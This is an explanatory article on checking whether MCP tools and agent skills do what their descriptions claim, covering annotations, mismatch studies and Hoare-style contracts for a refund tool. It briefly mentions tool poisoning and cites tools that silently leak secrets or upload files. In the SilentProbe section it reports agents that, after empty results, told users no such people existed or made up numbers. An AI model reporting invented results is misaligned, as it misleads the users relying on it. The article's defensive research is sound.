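# Verifying that an AI agent's tools do what their descriptions claim

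## What does an agent know about a tool before it calls it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which actions to take and calls tools to carry them out. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. To call one, the model writes out the tool's name and some arguments, other software runs the function, and the result comes back to the model as further input. The model chooses between tools using short descriptions written by the tools' suppliers. If a description is wrong, through carelessness or by design, the agent may make a payment or send data somewhere because of it. Engineers have several ways of checking whether a program does what its author promised, most of them older than language models, but it is not obvious how well they work for agents.

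The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that programs called servers use to offer tools to agents. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The current version dates from 28 July 2026. According to its release announcement, the main official software libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

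A server supplies tools and runs them. On the agent's side, software called a client requests the server's list of tools and makes the calls. Under the architecture in the official Model Context Protocol documentation, an application runs a separate client for each server it uses. The server can run on the user's machine or remotely, and it does not receive the whole conversation between user and agent. The agent receives tool definitions and results from the server, but not the code behind them.

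### One call, from the list to the result

Take an invented online shop whose server offers a tool called refund_order. The client begins by sending a request named `tools/list`. The server answers with a tool definition for each tool, which is everything the server publishes about it. For refund_order the definition is this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "title": "Refund an order",
  "description": "Refunds a paid order, up to the amount paid. Safe to retry with the same key.",
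  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "description": "Amount to refund, in cents"
      },
      "request_key": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A new key for each intended refund"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "request_key"]
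  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "refund_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_refunded": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["refund_id", "amount_refunded"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The two schemas use JSON Schema, a standard notation for specifying which fields a piece of data has and what types and ranges of values they allow. The caller makes up a string, the `request_key`, for each refund it intends, so that the server can recognise a repeated request and not pay twice.

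The client then gives the model all or part of the definition. MCP doesn't specify how, and its documentation lets each application decide how to use its model and manage the context. Applications typically present the description to the model, which uses it to determine when and how to call the tool, according to MCP's *Class Tool*, a reference page for the official C# library.

Suppose a customer writes that a $25 mug arrived in pieces. The model matches the complaint to "Refunds a paid order", picks refund_order and fills in the arguments. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. That is a "should", which in a specification of this kind marks a recommendation, where "must" marks an obligation. The client then sends the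 call (leaving aside some metadata that every real request carries):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1042",
      "amount": 2500,
      "request_key": "k-81f3"
    }
  }
}
```

The server runs its code, whatever that code is, and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
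    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"refund_id\": \"r-5590\", \"amount_refunded\": 2500}"
      }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "refund_id": "r-5590",
      "amount_refunded": 2500
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The client passes the result to the model, and the model tells the customer that the money is on its way. If the customer had paid only $20, a server that checks the amount would have returned a result with `isError` set to true and a message that the amount was too high. Clients should show such errors to the model so it can correct itself and try again. The error would have revealed something about the tool's real limits, but only after the model had called it.

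### What the protocol enforces, field by field

The server's author writes every field of the definition. The readers differ, and so do the rules.

| Field | Main reader | What MCP requires |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Client and model | An identifier for the tool. Recommended: up to 128 characters, no spaces, unique within the server |
| `title` | User | Optional; no rule about its content |
| `description` | Model | No rule about its content |
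| `inputSchema` | Model and server | A valid JSON Schema for an object. The server must validate all inputs |
| `outputSchema` | Client and model | Optional. If present, the server must return structured results that fit it, and the client should validate them |
| `annotations` | Client | Optional. The client must consider them untrusted unless they come from a trusted server |

The description contains most of the information about what a tool does, but it is subject to the fewest rules. A tool's author may leave it out. The C# library requires only a name and fills in a minimal input schema that accepts any object. The draft of the next version of the Model Context Protocol specification now explicitly marks the description as optional.

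In one case, the specification requires clients that connect over HTTP to drop a tool from the list because of how its author wrote the definition. The author can ask for an argument to be sent in the header of a web request as well as in the body, and these clients must exclude the tool if the header's name breaks the formatting rules. No comparable rule covers a false description, and it is hard to see how one could, because a client can inspect a header name but has nothing to compare the description with.

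Input schemas tend to be more reliable than descriptions because some libraries tie them to the running code. In the TypeScript API of mcp-use, a third-party library for building servers, the server's author supplies a single schema. The library publishes it as `inputSchema` and validates each incoming call against it before the tool's own code runs, so the published schema and the check are unlikely to diverge. The description is a string with no such tie to the code, and the author may well forget to update it when the code changes.

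### The shape of the result

An input schema limits what the caller may send, while an output schema is a modest claim about what the tool will do. It is the only claim about behaviour that MCP makes checkable. A client can validate the structured part of each result against the schema and, for example, reject a reply from `refund_order` that lacks a `refund_id` or gives a negative amount.

Authors can define the shape of a result fairly precisely. Since the July 2026 version, an output schema may be any valid JSON Schema of the 2020-12 edition, which includes conditions and combinations of sub-schemas. But the validator checks only the result. It cannot compare `amount_refunded` with the amount in the request or check the shop's records of what the customer paid. A server will pass whether it refunds $25 once, refunds $25 twice but reports one refund, or moves no money and makes up a `refund_id`.

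The check also leaves part of the result unvalidated. As the example shows, a result can carry the same output as both structured data and plain text, and the schema covers only the structured data. In a post on their August 2026 roadmap, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that a server's developer cannot tell which form a given client will show the model. A client may therefore validate the structured data but show the model the text. The specification recommends that the text repeat the structured data, but in an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the text accompanying a list of two users begins "Found 2 users" and gives only their names and email addresses, omitting the identifiers in the structured version. The maintainers plan to redesign tool results, and their roadmap of 16 November, Model Context Protocol (2026), sets the next release of the specification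 for 30 March 2027.

### Side effects and the four annotations

A side effect is any change or transmission that a call causes beyond the result it returns. The side effects of refund_order would include a transfer of money, a new entry in the shop's ledger, and perhaps an email to the customer. None of these appears in the output schema, and the description mentions only the refund.

Four of MCP's annotations are meant to describe a tool's behaviour in a form that software can read, and each is either true or false. The type definitions in the official Python library, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, give their meanings and defaults. The examples of what a client might do with each come from a blog post by the MCP maintainers, reviewing annotations about a year after introducing them in March 2025.

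| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true | refund_order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may perform destructive updates; if false, it only adds | true | Show a warning first | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure | true |
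| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities | true | Scrutinise the output for untrusted content | true |

The annotations about destructive changes and repeated calls matter only when the tool is not read-only. The defaults are cautious. If the tool's author gives no annotations, a client should assume that the tool changes things, perhaps destructively, that calling it again may do further damage, and that it reaches outside its own system. The maintainers acknowledge that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

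Three of refund_order's four values are the defaults, so they give a client no reason to take less care. Only `idempotentHint` departs from its default, and it is the one that could cost money. If the connection drops after the client sends the call but before the result arrives, the client cannot tell whether the refund went through. If it relies on the annotation, it sends the same call again with the same key. If the server ignores the key, the customer receives $50 for a $25 mug, and the second reply fits the output schema as well as the first would have. The same author wrote the description, so its claim that the call is "Safe to retry with the same key" does not independently confirm the annotation.

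The vocabulary is also coarse. An honest author could label a refund either destructive or non-destructive, since it adds an entry to the ledger but takes money out of an account. "Read-only" is ambiguous too. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the C# library's page on annotations, defines read-only tools as having no side effects beyond the use of computing resources, meaning that they don't create, update or delete data in any system. A tool that looks up an order and sends a copy to another company might still count as read-only under the shorter definition in the table, since its author could say that nothing in the shop had changed.

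The maintainers do not present annotations as guarantees. They wrote that if a proposed annotation's value depends on its being true, the proposal is really for a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

### Documentation for a programmer, description for a model

Programmers have always worked from other people's documentation, which may be out of date. A programmer adding refunds to the shop's website might start from the same two sentences that the model gets. Before any customer's money moved, though, the programmer could call the function in a test account, send the same key twice and check the balance, or read the source code. The programmer would then write the calling code based on what they learned, and a colleague could review it. An error in the documentation would probably waste an afternoon of the programmer's time.

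An agent may first encounter refund_order while a customer is waiting, and may pay the refund seconds after reading the description. The model has to guess whatever the description's two sentences leave out, such as whether earlier partial refunds count against "the amount paid" and how long the server stores a key. *Class Tool* advises authors to include constraints and prerequisites in the description, and notes that a well-written one significantly reduces incorrect calls. But the August roadmap post points out that with a hundred tools on a server, the model has to process the entire list before the user has asked anything, and its choice of tool tends to get worse as the list grows. An author who keeps descriptions short for that reason will leave conditions out.

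A confirmation prompt is of limited help. The person approving the refund can judge whether $25 is the right amount for a broken mug, but has no more evidence than the model about what the server does with the key. When the maintainers wrote their post on annotations, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

An agent can read a tool's source code or try the tool with a test account, as the programmer does, but only if someone has arranged this outside the protocol, because a tool definition has no standard field for either. For example, a coding agent with access to a local server's files can read the source, and the shop could give its agent a test account.

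## How often do tools do something other than what they say?

Researchers studied this question in phone apps a decade before agents had tools to call. An Android app requests permissions, such as access to the address book, and its developer writes a description for the app store. The program WHYPER (2013) searched the description for a sentence explaining why the app needed a given permission. AutoCog (2014) did much the same, but learned from a large collection of apps which phrases go with which permissions. CHABADA (2014) compared descriptions with behaviour. It grouped apps by the topics of their descriptions and flagged any app whose use of sensitive system functions was unusual for its group, such as a weather app that sends text messages. People read those descriptions and could decide not to install the app, and Android enforced the permissions whatever the description said. *Description-Code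 Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with an MCP tool, by contrast, the model plans directly from the description.

### Functions missing from a server's documents

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, collected 10,240 MCP servers from online marketplaces and compared each server's documents with its source code. Their program, MCPDiFF, parses the source files without running the server, lists the functions and records which function calls which. It treats every function that no other function calls as an entry point and follows the calls from there to build call chains. In the shop's server, a chain might begin at the function behind `refund_order`, continue to one that looks up the order, and end at one that sends a request to the payment company. MCPDiFF needs the whole chain because the first function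 may be only a few lines long, with most of the behaviour in the functions called after it.

A language model then reads each chain and writes down what it does. A model also reads the server's README file (the developer's introduction for people who might install the software) and similar files, and lists the features they describe. MCPDiFF converts each item in both lists into an embedding, a series of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If the code has a function for cancelling orders, for example, and no documented feature has an embedding close to it, MCPDiFF counts that function as undocumented. It then assigns the server one of four levels based on the share of the code's functions that the documents cover.

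| Match level | Functions covered by the documents | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | Under 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The bottom two levels contain 1,393 servers. That is the "around 13%" that Li and colleagues give as their main result (13.6% before rounding).

MCPDiFF detects functions in the code that the documents omit, but not documented features that the code lacks, because the researchers were looking for functions that an author might have concealed. They report no comparison between MCPDiFF's results and human judgments, so its error rate is unknown.

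Three named cases show what MCPDiFF can find and where its results are hard to interpret. The documents of longport-mcp, a server for a financial trading service, leave out the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`, which place and cancel real trades. The documents of zerops-mcp describe read-only access to GitHub, but the code includes a function called `updateUser` that changes user information. And mcpx-py, a framework for building MCP servers, contains an undocumented function, `killtree`, that can terminate any process on the machine along with its descendants. But these functions may not be tools. MCPDiFF counts any function that nothing else in the code calls as an entry point, and the model may have no way to call it. If `submit_order` is a tool, it appears by name in the server's tool list, which the model receives, so the README's omission would mislead the person who installed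 the server rather than the model.

The table below compares the documents of more and less popular servers. Li and colleagues grouped the servers by their stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site where users can mark projects they like. The last column adds up their counts for partial and rare matches.

| GitHub stars | Servers | Full match | Partial or rare match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 7,858 | 53.5% | 13.6% |
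| 10–99 | 1,874 | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| 100–999 | 404 | 44.1% | 9.4% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 86 | 29.1% | 24.4% |
| 10,000 or more | 19 | 21.1% | 26.3% |

Full matches become less common as popularity rises, likely because popular projects tend to have more functions and a single undocumented function rules out a full match. The study does not control for project size. The researchers also note that the most popular group has no rare matches, but that group has only 19 servers. Even at the least popular group's rate of 3.5%, there would be about an even chance of finding no rare matches among 19 servers. The marketplace comparisons use larger samples. Partial and rare matches made up 22% of the servers from mcpmarket, against 14% from smithery and 11% from mcp_world.

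### Mismatches between a single tool and its description

Shi and colleagues worked at the level of the tool and used the text that the model reads. They treat a tool T as a pair: D is everything the model can see (the name, the input schema and the description) and C is the code. They then define description-code inconsistency, or DCI, as follows:

```
DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
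```

Φ stands for the tool's functions and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings. "Claim" marks what D conveys, and "act" marks what C does. The tool is inconsistent if it lacks a function the description claims, has a function the description omits, or has an effect the description does not disclose. A warning about an effect that never happens does not make the tool inconsistent, which seems reasonable because the warning only leads to some unneeded caution. The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers stale documentation as well as deceit. This differs from tool poisoning, where someone writes text into a tool definition to steer the model.

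Suppose the shop's server ignores the request key. The description of `refund_order` includes "Safe to retry with the same key", so Φ_claim contains something that Φ_act lacks, and the tool is inconsistent. If the server also emails the customer, the second half of the formula also holds, because the description doesn't mention an email. Taken literally, this standard is so strict that a tool would fail it by writing one undocumented line to a log file.

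The researchers divide inconsistency into seven subtypes, four for functions and three for side effects. The table gives one real case of each from their study. Some of these also fit a second subtype.

| Subtype | Description | What the code did |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Echo a message as a tool." | Returned the message with a secret key from the server's environment attached |
| Overclaimed function | Submits an order to an exchange after "explicit user approval" | Submitted the order at once |
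| Misclaimed function | Looks up local weather forecasts | Looked up currency exchange rates |
| Ambiguous function | "Process some data." | Put two inputs into a fixed sentence |
| Resource overconsumption | Sends a document away for processing and returns its text | Also saved intermediate files, which pile up with each call |
| State mutation | "Save the generated server code to a file." | Also changed the file's permissions |
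| Data leakage | "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR." | Uploaded the PDF to an outside service |

To find such cases at scale, Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, which also analyzes source code without running it. For each tool, DCIChecker collects the function that implements it and the project's own functions called from there, up to three levels deep. It adds a list of sensitive operations, such as network requests and reads of environment variables, with their arguments when it can determine them. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the code and the list with the tool's description.

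The model judges each pair twice. The direct prompt describes it as a specialist in finding consistent pairs, and the reverse prompt as a specialist in finding inconsistent ones. Both contain the same seven definitions. DCIChecker accepts the two answers if they agree, including on the subtype. If they differ, a third prompt gives the model both sets of reasons for arbitration. This prompt instructs the model to examine the code and description before considering either side, and to separate real violations from trivial ones. So in practice the checker is more lenient than the formula, and a log file would probably pass.

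The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was put. The researchers tested the prompts on 400 real tools that they had labelled by hand. With the direct prompt alone, the model found only 47% of the inconsistent tools. With the reverse prompt alone, it found all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full procedure, which asks both ways, needed arbitration for 153 of the 400 tools. Of the tools it flagged, 96% were inconsistent (its precision), and it found 97% of all the inconsistent tools (its recall).

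DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, and 2,170 of the tools had no description. The official Python library uses the comment at the top of a function when the tool's author supplies no description, and the researchers suspect that some authors don't know this and leave the comment out. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 tools as inconsistent with their descriptions, which is 11.20% of the tools with a description and 9.93% of all the tools. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total.

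Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Mismatches in function, including overclaiming, made up 75.2%, and undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%. Just 183 servers, 8.27% of the total, accounted for 60.3% of the inconsistent tools. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of those tools shared their server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers carry the same habits and templates from one tool to the next. If that is right, one bad description is a reason to check the server's other tools.

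### How many mismatches did the checker miss?

The 97% recall is probably too high for the whole collection because the researchers sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged tools. Of the 200 tools DCIChecker had flagged, 8 were false alarms, and it had missed 5 inconsistencies among the 200 unflagged tools. In the full collection, unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one, so each miss in the sample represents about 76 tools, while each correct detection represents fewer than 10.

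The correction below is a new calculation from the published counts, not a result that Shi and colleagues report. It gives each half of the sample its proper weight:

```
correctly flagged:    1,907 × 0.96            ≈ 1,831
missed:              15,123 × 0.025           ≈   378
recall:               1,831 / (1,831 + 378)   ≈   83%
prevalence:          (1,831 + 378) / 17,030   ≈   13%
```

On this estimate, DCIChecker detects about five in six inconsistent tools, and about 13% of tools with a description are inconsistent, rather than 11.2%.

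The corrected figures are quite uncertain because they depend on 5 misses in a sample of 200. A standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.8% to 5.7%, or about 120 to 870 missed tools. Recall could then be anywhere from 68% to 94%, and prevalence from 11% to 16%. These ranges don't account for any errors in the human labels, which two of the researchers assigned, with a third settling disagreements. Checking another thousand unflagged tools by hand would narrow the ranges considerably.

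### Why the two studies disagree

The corrected 13% is a share of tools, while MCPDiFF's 13% is a share of servers, so the match is a coincidence. DCIChecker's comparable figure is more than twice as high, with 35% of servers having at least one inconsistent tool.

Much of that gap comes from the studies' different thresholds for counting a server. DCIChecker counts any server with at least one bad tool, while MCPDiFF's 13% includes only servers whose documents miss more than about a fifth of the code's functions. If a single undocumented function were enough, MCPDiFF's figure would be 48%, the share of servers without a full match.

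The studies are also based on different texts. A README is written for people and usually covers the whole project, including how to install it, while a tool's description is often a sentence or two. A server can have a thorough README and misleading tool descriptions, or the reverse. Tool descriptions, which DCIChecker uses, are the better text for determining what an agent will wrongly believe about a tool.

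MCPDiFF leaves out overclaiming, the largest subtype in DCIChecker's results. Shi and colleagues had no version of MCPDiFF they could run, so they rebuilt it from its published description and tested it on 280 inconsistent tools they had constructed for the test, 40 of each subtype. It caught 38 of the 40 data leaks but only 11 of the 40 overclaims and 3 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions. DCIChecker caught 263 of the 280. DCIChecker's lead is not surprising, since the test follows its own taxonomy, but the pattern of MCPDiFF's misses fits its design. On the real tools from the labelled sample, DCIChecker caught 192 of 197 inconsistent tools and the rebuilt MCPDiFF caught 90. This second comparison is less informative, because those 192 tools were in the sample as a result of DCIChecker flagging them.

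Both programs need the source code, so neither study covers remote servers whose operators keep their code private. Neither study checks annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of annotations on 98,291 tools offered by remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. About 26% of the tools had no annotations, and another 39.9% had the same set of values: read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so the census doesn't show how often the annotations are wrong. It does give some reason to doubt that tool authors choose the values carefully, because on 52.8% of the tools, the author had marked the tool read-only and also filled in the hint about destructive changes, which has no meaning for a read-only tool. One large publisher accounts for much of this, and without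 it the share falls to 26%.

### Calls that report success

Comparing a tool's description with its code can miss faults that appear only when the tool runs. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) looked for such faults in bug reports for *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*. They gathered closed issues from 279 GitHub repositories that provide MCP servers, used language models to identify and group the bug reports, and then read 407 MCP-related ones by hand. They assigned 419 labels because some reports described more than one fault.

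Five of the labels are in the category "tool execution logic", in which the software logs an operation as successful although it didn't have the intended effect. The causes include ignored parameters, wrong assumptions about the state of another component, and changes that never reach the underlying system. In the shop, the server might log "refunded" although the payment company never received the request, and the output schema would not catch the error.

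The five cases are 1.2% of the 419 bug reports, not of tools or calls, so they do not give the rate at which tools fail silently. A fault is counted only if somebody noticed it, reported it and saw the report closed, and a false success is much easier to overlook than a crash. Taraghi and colleagues also surveyed 41 practitioners, of whom 53% had met faults in calling or executing tools. That question combined ten kinds of fault, from wrong web addresses to timeouts, so the result does not show how often tools do something other than what they say.

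*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from MCPDiFF, called live commercial services and compared the answers. One service searches for people by seniority and company size. A search for the seniority `vp` with the size range written as "51,200" returned 28,417 people. With the range written as "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no range. The service had ignored the hyphenated range and reported success. A search for `vice_president` instead of `vp` returned nobody, again with no error.

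The researchers turned this comparison into a general test. For each parameter, they called the service without it, with a valid value, and with a slightly altered value. If the altered call gave the same result as the call without the parameter, the service had ignored the altered value. They scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors, and set aside those where the service had correctly understood the altered value. When the schema stated a parameter's limits in a form software could check, all 111 bad values produced an error. When only the prose description stated the limits, 44 of 61 bad values failed silently.

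The calls went through Monid, a company that gives access to many services through one interface, and Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached a vendor. The result is therefore limited evidence about the vendors. It shows that a validator can enforce a limit written in a schema but not one written only in a sentence. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Monid. The services were cheap and read-only, so the sample would not have included a tool like `refund_order`. The 44 of 61 figure applies only to calls with bad values.

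Agents do make such calls, though. SilentProbe also tested twelve language models on ordinary search tasks. One parameter accepted at least 17 department names, but its description gave only "executive" as an example. The models chose a value outside the accepted list in all 88 attempts. When the schema listed the accepted values, they did so in none of 89 attempts.

The agents then continued to a final answer. In 94 runs, the last search returned no records. The agent tried another value in 11 of those runs but never recovered a result. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, though often with some hedging, and in 12% it made up a number.

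### Agent skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts to run, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The main file, usually called `SKILL.md`, has much the same role as a tool's description. The agent can usually open the scripts too.

*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,556 skills that included code. It counted a skill as inconsistent if its code did something relevant to security that the description did not cover, such as reading a password or sending local data to an outside service. By this standard, 428 skills (9.4%) were inconsistent. In another 24.3%, the code was only more specific than the description, for example by writing a report to a particular folder when the description mentioned only a report. The most common problem by far was code that used credentials and passed them to an external service when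 the description mentioned neither. This occurred in 212 of the 413 inconsistent skills that the researchers' program, SkillScope, also detected.

Two of the researchers reviewed all 4,556 skills without seeing each other's verdicts or the program's, so SkillScope's recall of 96.5% doesn't need the reweighting that DCIChecker's does. But each reviewer took only about nine working days, or roughly a minute per skill. Some skills have many files, and in a minute a reviewer could easily overlook a data flow that runs through several of them, so the true figure may be higher than 9.4%.

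Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a far higher rate in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*. They found at least one inconsistency in 67.4% of 488 skills from GitHub and in 64.4% of 87 benchmark skills written under more controlled conditions, and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in total. Their definition is much wider than that of He and colleagues. It includes contradictions between two documents in the same skill, and instructions that assume software the user may not have. Only about a third of the inconsistencies in the GitHub skills were between documents and code. He and colleagues also count only behaviour that the description leaves out, while Fan and colleagues mostly discard such cases as harmless and concentrate on overclaims and contradictions. Neither the 9.4% nor the 67% is a general rate of dishonest or broken skills.

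Fan and colleagues also tested how the inconsistencies affect an agent's work, which the other studies of descriptions and code did not. They built 49 tasks, each around one real inconsistency, and wrote a minimally repaired version of each skill. Three models attempted every task three times with no skill, three times with the original skill and three times with the repaired version. An automatic check scored each output from 0 to 1.

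| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 |

On average, a flawed skill was still much better than none. Repairing the flaw helped Haiku six times as much as DeepSeek. All three models read the skill in nearly every run, so the difference came from what they did after reading it. Haiku followed the inconsistency to a wrong result in 30% of its runs and DeepSeek in 12%, because DeepSeek more often noticed the problem and worked around it. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, and stronger ones might well recover more often. The tasks were designed to make the agent run into the flaw, so these percentages overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

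Overclaims accounted for 41 of the 97 runs in which an agent failed after following an inconsistency, more than any other type. Agents recovered in 13 of the 18 cases where the documents and the code directly contradicted each other. An agent that can read both files can spot a contradiction fairly easily, but one that calls a tool through MCP normally has only the description, with nothing to compare it with until the result comes back.

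## What would a contract for a tool say?

In all the studies of mismatched tools, a person or a language model had to decide what a description such as "Process some data" meant before deciding whether the code did it. A contract leaves much less to interpretation. It is a checkable statement of what a tool requires from its caller and what it guarantees in return. The caller must make sure the requirement, called the precondition, is true before a call. If the precondition held, the tool must make sure the guarantee, called the postcondition, is true after the call.

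### Hoare's triple

Programmers worked out the underlying theory long before there were agents. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces it through three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare's paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation `P {Q} R`, which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. Most people now write `{P} C {Q}`, where C is the program and Q is the postcondition.

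Here is a triple for the line of the shop's code that records a refund. The symbol `:=` stores a new value in a variable.

```
{ refunded + amount ≤ paid }  refunded := refunded + amount  { refunded ≤ paid }
```

Hoare's rule for assignments produces the precondition mechanically. It takes the condition that should be true afterwards and replaces the variable with the expression that the program assigns to it. Here, replacing `refunded` with `refunded + amount` in the right-hand condition gives the left-hand one. If a customer has paid $80 and the shop has already returned $30, the largest refund that meets the precondition is $50. The rule covers every possible amount, not just those that somebody tried in a test.

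If the postcondition of one triple is the precondition of the next, the two can be chained into a single triple that covers both steps. A valid triple also remains valid with a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition, because the new triple is a weaker claim.

Hoare also proposed such assertions as documentation, calling them the most rigorous way to express a subroutine's purpose and proper use. Forty years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled wanting axioms strong enough for programmers to write correct programs but weak enough to allow many implementations. A contract for `refund_order` should likewise specify what happens to the customer's money but leave the choice of database to the shop.

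A triple applies only if the program terminates successfully. A server that pays a customer twice and then crashes before replying has therefore not violated its triple. A call without a reply is one of the most dangerous cases for an agent, so the contract has to cover what happens when the agent retries the call.

### Dividing the duties

Bertrand Meyer built Hoare's conditions into a programming language, Eiffel, and explained them by analogy with business contracts. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) gives the example of a courier in Paris. The customer must pay 100 francs and provide a package that weighs no more than 5 kg and measures no more than 2 metres in each dimension. In return, the courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with a package that is too big, too heavy or unpaid for.

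The same division for `refund_order` would look like this:

| Party | Duties | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (caller) | Name a paid order, request a positive amount no larger than what remains, and make up a new key for each intended refund | The customer gets the money back once |
| Server (supplier) | Refund exactly that amount, once, and change nothing else | No need to refund unpaid orders or excessive amounts |

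Meyer adds a "No Hidden Clauses" rule, under which a caller who meets the listed conditions is entitled to the result. If the shop refuses refunds after 30 days, the tool's author has to list that condition. The contract also establishes who is at fault, since a false precondition is a bug in the caller and a false postcondition is a bug in the supplier. When a refund goes wrong, the shop could then tell whether the model made an improper request or the server mishandled a proper one.

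Meyer's advice that a routine should not test its own precondition does not work well for agents. He argues that redundant checks make software more complex and that complexity causes bugs, which is reasonable when the same programmers can correct the calling code. But a shop should not pay out money on the assumption that a language model has subtracted correctly, and MCP requires servers to validate their inputs anyway.

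Even a careful agent cannot always guarantee the precondition. Meyer describes a program that checks that a queue has room and then tries to add an item, but another program has filled the queue in between. Similarly, an agent might look up an order and see $50 left to refund, but a clerk refunds $10 before the agent's call arrives. The agent also needs a way to look up the balance. Andersen (2009) explains in *CLR Inside Out* that Microsoft's Code Contracts, a library for adding contracts to .NET programs, allows a precondition to refer only to data that callers can see, so that they have a chance of satisfying it. To meet that standard, the shop would have to offer a second tool for looking up orders.

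The simplest solution is to define what happens when the conditions are not met. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) specifies two versions of an operation that removes an item from a collection. One requires a non-empty collection, while the other accepts an empty one but signals "empty". Meyer calls the first style demanding and the second tolerant, and regards the choice as a practical one. For a tool that moves money, the tolerant style seems clearly better.

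### The contract for refund_order

The contract below uses a made-up notation similar to that of several real languages. The word `old` marks a value as it was when the call began.

```
refund_order(order_id, amount, request_key)

state
  paid[o]        what the customer has paid for order o
  refunded[o]    what the payment provider has returned for order o
  completed[k]   the order, amount and refund_id of the refund made with key k
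  sent           every message the server has sent, and to whom

requires  NEW or RETRY, judged when the call begins, where
  NEW    =  request_key is not in completed
            and the order exists and is paid
            and 0 < amount ≤ paid[order_id] − refunded[order_id]
  RETRY  =  completed[request_key] has this order_id and this amount

ensures
  if NEW     refunded[order_id] = old refunded[order_id] + amount
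             completed = old completed plus an entry for request_key
  if RETRY   refunded = old refunded  and  completed = old completed
  in both    the result gives the refund_id and amount in completed[request_key]

changes only   refunded[order_id], completed, sent
sends only     to the payment provider

otherwise      returns isError = true and changes nothing
```

The definition of `refunded` matters because if it referred to the shop's own ledger, a server could satisfy the contract by updating the ledger without contacting the payment provider. Bug reports describe this kind of false success.

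Now take an order for which the customer has paid $80 and received $30 back. (The real tool counts in cents.) The agent makes four calls in a row:

| Call | Refunded before | Condition that applies | Result | Refunded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 with key k-1 | $30 | NEW, since 50 ≤ 80 − 30 | Pays $50 | $80 |
| $50 with key k-1 again | $80 | RETRY | Returns the first refund's details | $80 |
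| $50 with key k-2 | $80 | Neither, since 50 > 80 − 80 | Error | $80 |
| $20 with key k-1 | $80 | Neither, since the amount differs from the recorded one | Error | $80 |

Someone writing the contract might easily include only the conditions under NEW and omit the check on the key. In the second call, $50 would then exceed the remaining $0, so a retry that is safe according to the tool's description would violate the precondition. The agent might conclude from the error that the refund had failed.

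The same omission would be worse with a smaller refund. Suppose the agent requests $20 when $50 remains, loses the connection and tries again. The retry satisfies the simple precondition because $30 is left, and the simple postcondition requires `refunded` to grow by another $20. A server that follows the contract would have to pay twice, so the precondition and the postcondition each need a separate branch for the retry.

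Experienced engineers also make mistakes like this. Andersen reports that the team behind .NET's base libraries added postconditions that seemed obvious, then had to change or remove several after finding in testing that they were false in corner cases.

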